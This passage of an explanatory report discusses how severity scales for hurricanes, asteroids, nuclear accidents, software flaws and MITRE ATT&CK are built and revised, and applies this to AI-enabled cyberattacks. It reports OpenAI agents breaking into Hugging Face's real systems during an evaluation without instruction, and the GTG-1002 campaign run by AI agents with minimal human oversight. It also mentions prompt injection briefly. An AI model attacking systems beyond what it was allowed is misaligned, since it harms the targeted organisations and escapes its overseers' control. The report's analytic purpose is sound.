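In Berkeley Lab's *In a warming world, climate scientists consider category 6 hurricanes* (2024), Kossin says the paper's results are "not meant to propose changes to this scale" but to raise awareness that the risk from Category 5 winds has grown. Press coverage, however, treated the paper as a call to change the scale, as in *Hurricane scale needs category 6 to reflect climate change-driven increase*.

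The Associated Press (2024) reported that several specialists, including Craig Fugate, a former head of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, and the atmospheric scientist Kristen Corbosiero, saw no need for a Category 6. One objection was that Category 5 already means catastrophic damage. The official description of Category 5 is that most framed houses in some areas are destroyed and the area is uninhabitable for weeks or months, so it is hard to see what residents or emergency managers would do differently for a Category 6. Corbosiero said she might change her mind if a storm in the Gulf reached that strength.

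The other main objection to a sixth hurricane category is that it would still measure only wind. Raveen Das, who manages New Zealand's Tropical Cyclone Warning Centre, told ScienceAlert that water causes the most common and widespread damage. A slow Category 2 that floods a city can be worse than a Category 5 that crosses empty coast, although its lower category suggests otherwise. Kossin and Wehner accept that a sixth category wouldn't solve this problem.

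### Asteroids and the Torino scale

Unlike the tornado scale, the Torino scale for asteroids has kept its unused upper levels. The scale, which astronomers adopted in 1999, runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the damage it would do, so it measures risk more than severity. At level 8 and above, a damaging collision is certain, and at level 10 it could cause a global climatic catastrophe.

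Astronomers had not used levels 5 to 10 of the Torino asteroid scale through 2025. The highest rating they had given was a 4, in December 2004, to the asteroid now called Apophis, which they then thought had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2029. The next highest was a 3, given to 2024 YR4 early in 2025. Its estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2032 peaked at 3.1% that February, higher than the figure for Apophis, but it was much smaller and threatened only local destruction. Further observations soon reduced both ratings, and both are now 0.

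Nobody seriously proposes deleting the unused asteroid levels, because other evidence supports them. Craters and the fossil record show that large impacts have happened, and astronomers can calculate the energy of an impact from the object's mass and speed. LSU Law's *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* reproduces the official estimate that level 10 events occur once per 100,000 years or less often. At that rate, the chance of one in the scale's first 26 years was at most about 1 in 4,000, so it is unsurprising that level 10 is empty.

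When astronomers revised the Torino scale in 2005, they changed the wording but not the numbers or calculations. Levels 2 to 4, originally described as "meriting concern", now merit "attention by astronomers". According to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, critics had complained that the scale was scaring people. Richard Binzel, who created the scale, explained in The Planetary Society's *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* that the old version hadn't separated objects that interest astronomers from objects that should interest the public. The wording needed fixing at levels that astronomers were using or might soon use, not at the top, where the scale describes global catastrophe.

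### A nuclear scale with Chernobyl at the top

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990, four years after Chernobyl. That accident was rated level 7, the highest, so the top level had a real example from the start, unlike F6 and the top British cyber level, which have never had one.

But the nuclear scale had no level above 7, the rating given to Chernobyl. In April 2011, a month after the Fukushima Daiichi accident, Japan raised the accident's rating from 5 to 7. Japanese authorities' two estimates of the release at the time were equivalent to 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131. The figure for Chernobyl was about 5.2 million, or 8 to 14 times as much. The levels are meant to be roughly ten times apart, so the two accidents got the same rating despite differing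 by about one level. Officials then had to explain that Fukushima was not equivalent to Chernobyl.

An empty level 8 above Chernobyl would not have separated Chernobyl from Fukushima, because both accidents would still have been rated 7. The scale's designers would have needed a boundary between the two, and in 1990 they had no second case to suggest where to put it. An unused top level therefore does not guarantee that a scale will distinguish between the cases that later occur.

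### Whether empty levels make lower ones look mild

A 1985 experiment on survey questions gives this worry some support. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. One group chose from answers ranging from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's answers ranged from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". In the first group, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second.

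People apparently took the middle of the list to be normal. Those with the shorter range, whose answers fell nearer the top, also rated television as more important in their own lives. By the same logic, a Category 3 could look more ordinary with two levels above it than at the top of a three-level scale.

The comparison is loose because people have only a vague idea of how much television they watch, while anyone who lost work because of the Jaguar Land Rover shutdown had better evidence of its severity than a category number. The Torino scale is also counterevidence, since the word "concern" caused alarm even though ratings of 2 to 4 sat below at least six higher levels. However, asteroids would probably frighten people under any label.

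A simple experiment could test whether unused upper levels make an attack seem less severe. Researchers could give three groups the same account of a cyberattack and call it a level 3. The first group would see a scale that ends at level 3, the second would see a scale with two more levels, and the third would see the longer scale with a note that the top two levels had never been assigned. If the third group judged the attack as severely as the first, a short note beside the unused levels would be enough to correct the effect.

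### What carries over to cyberattacks

The tornado record suggests checking what evidence would separate any unused level from the level below, and whether that evidence would survive the event. Recorded Future's malware scale might fail this check. Its top level requires AI agents to run whole campaigns with no human oversight, but the traces on a victim's network could look the same whether or not a person approved each step. Investigators without the attackers' own records would then struggle to tell whether a campaign had reached the top level.

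Before adopting new criteria, agencies should also re-grade old cases under them. If the top level loses cases it used to hold, the new criteria are the cause. The asteroid revision suggests spending more effort wording the levels that officials will use every year than the one they may never use.

Frequency estimates carry over less well to AI misuse and cyber threats. Because earlier tornadoes don't change how later ones behave, Lyza and colleagues could use 133 years of tornadoes to show that the gap was suspicious. Climate change weakens that assumption for hurricanes, but hurricanes don't change in response to the scale or to coastal defences. Attackers study defences and change their methods, so ten years without a particular kind of attack may show only that it wasn't yet worth attempting.

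Further observation also resolves less uncertainty about a cyber threat than about an asteroid. An asteroid's orbit is fixed by physics, and tracking it nearly always brings its rating down to 0. Defenders could watch Volt Typhoon for years without learning whether China will order it to attack, and the hackers may change their plans if they notice they are being watched.

Attackers can also react to the scale itself. Suppose a government announces that it will retaliate against any attack that reaches its top level. A criminal group may stop just short of the threshold, or divide one large attack into several that look unrelated. A hostile state that wants to show its strength may aim for the top level. If no attack reaches that level for 20 years, the threat of retaliation may have worked, or nobody may have been able to carry out such an attack. Deterrence would be a good reason to keep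 the level, but the record of incidents alone could not show that it was working.

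## Revising a scale when a new type of attack appears

Attackers change their methods, so anyone who maintains a cyber severity scale will eventually have to grade a case that its designers didn't plan for. A new method alone is not a reason to change the scale, since a damage scale can grade an attack however it happened. Four situations do call for a review:

| Trigger | Example | Changes to consider |
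|---|---|---|
| A first case reaches a reserved level | An attack costs $25 billion on the invented damage scale | Replace the hypothetical anchor with the real case, or write criteria if the level is a placeholder |
| A case fits no level | A $30 billion loss falls between a band that ends at $10 billion and one that begins at $100 billion | Move a boundary or add a dimension |
| Many cases crowd at the maximum | Two campaigns of very different size both score 100 | Split the top level or add one above it |
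| The baseline moves | Every scanner now detects a flaw that only one AI model could once find | Rescore, choose a new anchor or retire the level |

The first case at a reserved level requires little revision of the scale if the level already has criteria. A placeholder level without criteria is harder to revise, because the designers have to write them when the victim, its insurer and the government may all want a particular rating. The designers can reduce this pressure by testing the draft criteria on older cases before they rate the new one. They should also state publicly that they wrote the criteria after the case occurred.

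Adding a level above an open-ended top level splits the old top level, which can change past ratings. Level 5 on the invented scale covers any attack that costs $20 billion or more. Suppose three attacks cost $25 billion, $60 billion and $2 trillion. A new level 6 starting at $1 trillion would move the largest attack out of level 5. If level 5 had stopped at $1 trillion, the largest attack would have had no level until level 6 was added, and the other two ratings would stay the same.

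When a scale's levels work but leave out something important, designers can add a dimension. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity label for ATLAS techniques, with the values feasible, demonstrated and realised. A technique can move from one value to the next as evidence accumulates, without changing its name or place in the catalogue.

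Re-anchoring changes the example or figure attached to a level so that the level keeps its meaning, for instance by raising a threshold in pounds to match inflation.

A scale's maintainers can retire a level or category with or without replacing it. In ATT&CK, MITRE "revokes" an entry that it replaces and "deprecates" one that it doesn't. An analyst can follow a revoked entry to its successor, but has to decide what to do with cases filed under a deprecated one. Retirement isn't always permanent; in October 2026, MITRE restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that it had last included nine versions earlier.

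### A behaviour without an identifier

A missing category is harder to notice than an overcrowded level. ATT&CK groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting into a network or stealing data. When Guru and colleagues mapped 13,873 actions by banned Claude users to ATT&CK, every action fitted an existing entry. But ATT&CK had no identifier for an AI system that links the stages of an attack, chooses the next step or carries out the work without human help.

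Finding a catalogue entry for every action in an attack was therefore poor evidence that the catalogue was complete. An analyst can match each scan and each stolen password to an entry, but this loses the connection between them. The gap shows when two measures conflict, as they did for GTG-1002, which had the maximum risk score but an unremarkable range of techniques.

MITRE's own campaign entry for GTG-1002 has the same gap. As of August 2026, it listed 26 techniques and sub-techniques, including one for obtaining AI tools, but none for orchestration. The detail that the agents worked "with minimal human involvement" appeared only in the introductory description, so a search by technique would miss it.

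In June 2026 Anthropic was discussing changes with MITRE and wanted new categories that would cut across the existing tactics. MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) announce "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Between the April and October releases, the main part of the catalogue, which covers attacks on organisations' networks, grew from 222 to 227 techniques and from 475 to 479 sub-techniques.

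A Japanese summary by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, mentions data theft through AI agents and prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds an AI model instructions that its operator didn't intend. A study guide by Rees, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, shows separate identifiers for direct and indirect prompt injection. None of these additions covers an AI system that runs an attack from start to finish, so the main gap apparently remained in version 20.

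It isn't obvious where MITRE should put orchestration. If MITRE added it as one more technique, GTG-1002's total would rise from 30 to 31 and the campaign would look as ordinary as before. A label for the whole campaign would be more useful. It could record whether a person chose each step, an AI system chose with a person's approval, or an AI system chose alone. Analysts would often lack the evidence to fill it in, though Anthropic had that evidence for GTG-1002 because the group was using Anthropic's model.

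Some delay is also part of ATT&CK's design. MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as "grounded in real-world observations", so it is not meant to reserve entries for attacks that nobody has seen. Orchestration already met that standard, because GTG-1002 had done it in 2025.

### Grading the Hugging Face break-in

People were behind GTG-1002, but in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, though no malicious user had told them to. The severity level an incident like this receives depends heavily on what the scale measures.

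Scores based on an attacker's intent are the hardest to apply here. ARiES grades people who misuse a model, and no person did so in this case. Suppose an analyst scored the agents anyway on three equally weighted components, with invented ratings of 0 for threat profile, 1 for the model's contribution and 0.3 for impact. Together these give a score of 43 out of 100. Even if agents acting on their own did everything GTG-1002 did, the zero for threat profile would limit their score to 67, well below GTG-1002's.

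Damage scales avoid this problem, since they can include accidents. The Cyber Monitoring Centre would count the losses in Britain, which might be too small to grade after a break-in at one foreign company. The OECD's AI incident monitor also uses harm as a test. In the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), a machine-written explanation classes the attack as an incident because the hackers stole data from government computers, even though they failed to reach the systems that control equipment. By the same reasoning, the Hugging Face break-in would be an incident if the agents stole or damaged anything, whatever their reason.

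A damage grade is weak because it would be the same if a human hacker had broken into the same systems and caused the same loss. Someone who saw only the grade would not learn that AI agents had attacked a real company without being told to.

On a capability scale, the break-in is evidence of what the models can do. Whether it shows the ability to attack hardened targets, as described in OpenAI's Critical level, depends on how well Hugging Face had protected its systems and how novel the attack was. Google's cyber level fits less well because it measures how much a model helps attackers, and no attacker was using the models in this case. Neither level covers whether a model that is able to attack will do so without being asked.

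On a literal reading, the break-in might be the first case at the top level of Recorded Future's malware scale, which rules out human oversight, even if the agents did little damage. One objection is that the scale grades malicious groups, and these agents were part of a test. But the target was real, so calling the event a test doesn't settle whether it counts as a case in the wild.

As of early December 2026, apparently nobody had published an official severity rating for the incident. Most of the changes that followed were to OpenAI's own procedures, such as its safety reviews before internal use. Those rules may prevent another break-in, but they don't include criteria for rating the severity of one.

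The label proposed above for GTG-1002 would help here if it also recorded who chose the target. Analysts could mark the Hugging Face attack as one that no person had directed, then grade its damage on an existing scale. They would not need a new severity level, which would wrongly suggest that every undirected attack is worse than every directed one.

### Ratings that change with the rules

Changing a scale can move old cases to a different level even when nobody has learned anything new about them. Under version 2 of CVSS, the US National Vulnerability Database rated every software flaw that scored from 7.0 to 10.0 as "high". Version 3, released in 2015, introduced a "critical" band starting at 9.0. A count of critical flaws across the two versions would therefore have risen from zero, even if the flaws were no worse than before.

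Scores changed as well as labels. Heartbleed, a flaw made public in 2014, let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Its score went from 5.0 (medium) under version 2 to 7.5 (high) under version 3. The calculations are:

version 2: (0.6 × 2.86 + 0.4 × 10.0 − 1.5) × 1.176 = 4.96, rounded to 5.0

version 3: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5

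In version 2, 2.86 measures the flaw's impact and 10.0 measures how easy it is to exploit. Version 3 adds together its own measures of impact and exploitability. Most of the rise came from a change in how assessors rate lost confidentiality. Under version 2, they rated the loss "partial" because attackers couldn't control which fragments they got. Version 3 allows a "high" rating when the leaked information is sensitive enough. If assessors had rated the loss "low" under version 3, Heartbleed would have scored 5.3, so the new formula accounts for only 0.3 of the 2.5-point rise.

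Some scores fell. POODLE, another 2014 flaw that exposed encrypted data, went from 4.3 (medium) to 3.4 (low). A "partial" loss under version 2 might be "low" or "high" under version 3, so old scores can't be converted with a single formula, and somebody has to reassess each flaw.

Renaming categories can cause similar trouble. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April report that version 19 of ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19*, the old tactic had accumulated more than 40 techniques, mixing ways to hide from security tools with ways to disable them. That was a good reason to split it, since defenders need different responses to the two.

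The split also made it harder to compare statistics across versions. Anthropic published its analysis five weeks later but had used version 18, in which Defense Evasion was the largest tactic and appeared in the activity of 84.4% of the accounts. If a later study reported a lower figure for Stealth alone, readers could wrongly conclude that evasion had become less common. Adding the Stealth and Defense Impairment figures wouldn't fix this, because many attackers do both and would be counted twice. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) notes that some techniques also belong to both tactics.

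Stealth kept the old tactic's identifier, TA0005, so a database that stores identifiers without version numbers could join the two series with no sign that the definition had changed. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out that no adversary changed their behavior on April 28.

### Ten incidents under two sets of rules

Revising a scale can make severe incidents seem more common even when the attacks have not changed. In an invented example, an agency rates each incident's damage and spread from 0 to 4, adds the two ratings, and calls a total of 6 or more "severe". At the end of 2027 it adds a third rating, from 0 to 2, for how much of the attack an AI system ran by itself, but leaves the cut-off at 6.

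| Incident | Year | Damage | Spread | AI autonomy | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2027 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 2027 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 2027 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 2027 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| F | 2028 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| G | 2028 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| H | 2028 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| I | 2028 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
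| J | 2028 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The agency publishes totals for 2027 under the old rules and totals for 2028 under the new ones. Severe incidents appear to triple, from one (E) to three (H, I and J). The whole rise comes from the revision, because each year has one severe incident under the old rules and three under the new ones. Reporters might well blame AI for the rise, since the agency has just started scoring AI's role.

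Rescoring reveals the mistake only if the incident files contain enough detail. Suppose nobody recorded AI's role in the 2027 incidents. Each could then gain 0, 1 or 2 points under the new rules, so the number of severe incidents that year could be anywhere from one to four. That range is too wide to show whether 2028 was worse.

The agency can score the 2028 incidents under the old rules because it recorded damage and spread in both years. It would find one severe incident in each year. When a revision adds a component, scoring new cases under both the old and new rules for a while is therefore safer than relying on old files.

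### When a revision looks like a retreat

AI developers revise the capability thresholds that they themselves have to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores measure what developers commit to in these documents, which may differ from what they do.

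The assessment found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. A developer may publish exactly the same edit whether it removed a test because models had made it useless or because a new model failed it. The lack of published reasons doesn't show that developers usually revise in bad faith.

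A stated risk tolerance would also help. Suppose a developer promises to keep the yearly chance of causing a thousand deaths below one in a million, and later raises one of its capability thresholds. Outsiders could ask for evidence that the risk is still below the promised limit. Without that limit, they could see that the threshold had moved but would have no stated standard for judging the change. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining their tolerances.

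Most developers also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and lack a process for detecting others. A developer without one may not learn that a category is missing until an incident like the one at Hugging Face occurs.

### Keeping revisions traceable

The easiest remedy is to attach a version number to every rating. In CVSS version 3 and later, a published score normally comes with a short code that gives the version and the rating for each component, so anyone can recalculate the score. MITRE gives a version number to each ATT&CK entry as well as each release, so an analyst can see whether a technique has changed since an old report.

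Besides listing the edits, a change log should give the reason for each change, the evidence behind it and the past cases whose severity level would change. MITRE publishes detailed logs in versions that people and software can read, and it explained the Defense Evasion split in March 2026, a month before the change took effect. Early notice gives users a chance to object and makes it harder to choose a reason afterwards. A detailed log can still contain a weak excuse, but critics can then dispute it instead of guessing what it was.

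Before adopting new rules, designers should apply them to a set of old cases and publish the results beside the original ratings. They should keep the original ratings because past decisions relied on them. If an insurer refused a claim in 2027 because an attack was "severe", a court would need the 2027 rating and the rules behind it, even if the attack would get a lower rating under the 2028 rules.

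Designers can also specify in advance what will trigger a review. For example, a rule could require a review within 90 days if three cases reach the maximum score within a year, or if two trained analysts cannot place a case on the scale. These numbers are arbitrary, but a fixed rule makes it harder to ignore an awkward case or to rewrite the scale just before a product launch. However, it can also tempt a scale owner who dislikes reviews to rate the third case slightly below the maximum.

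Someone outside the organisation that owns the scale needs to check the ratings and the revision together. In February 2026 MITRE announced an independent advisory council to support the long-term integrity of ATT&CK. An advisory council can warn against a bad change, but the owner normally makes the final decision. For jailbreak scales, Resilient Cyber argues that the worst outcome would be a separate severity system for every developer and regulator, which would leave security staff translating between them. A shared scale reduces that work, but each revision affects many more people, so outside review matters more.

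### How often to revise

MITRE released ATT&CK versions 18, 19 and 20 at six-month intervals, from October 2025 to October 2026. A catalogue of techniques can change that often because adding a technique usually doesn't change the existing entries. Revising a severity scale that often would do more harm, because moving a severity boundary can change the rating of every case near it.

Frequent revision matters most when people use a rating to decide what to do today. A jailbreak that gave attackers a rare ability in January may give them nothing new by June, and engineers relying on the old rating would work on the wrong problem. Stability matters more for statistics, laws and insurance contracts. If an agency changes its boundaries every year and never rescores past incidents, it can't compare severe incidents between years or estimate a trend.

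It seems best to update the parts of a scale at different speeds. Baselines and examples can change as soon as the evidence does, provided every rating has a date. New descriptive labels can also be added quickly, because they don't change the severity level. Boundaries between levels should change rarely and on an announced date, and analysts should score new cases under both sets of rules for at least a year.

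An attack that fits no level may occur between revisions. Forcing it into the nearest level hides the problem from whoever reviews the scale next. Analysts can instead grade the parts that fit, such as the financial loss, mark the overall level as provisional, and record which criterion failed. Responders can then act on the provisional level while the scale's designers decide whether one unusual case justifies new rules.
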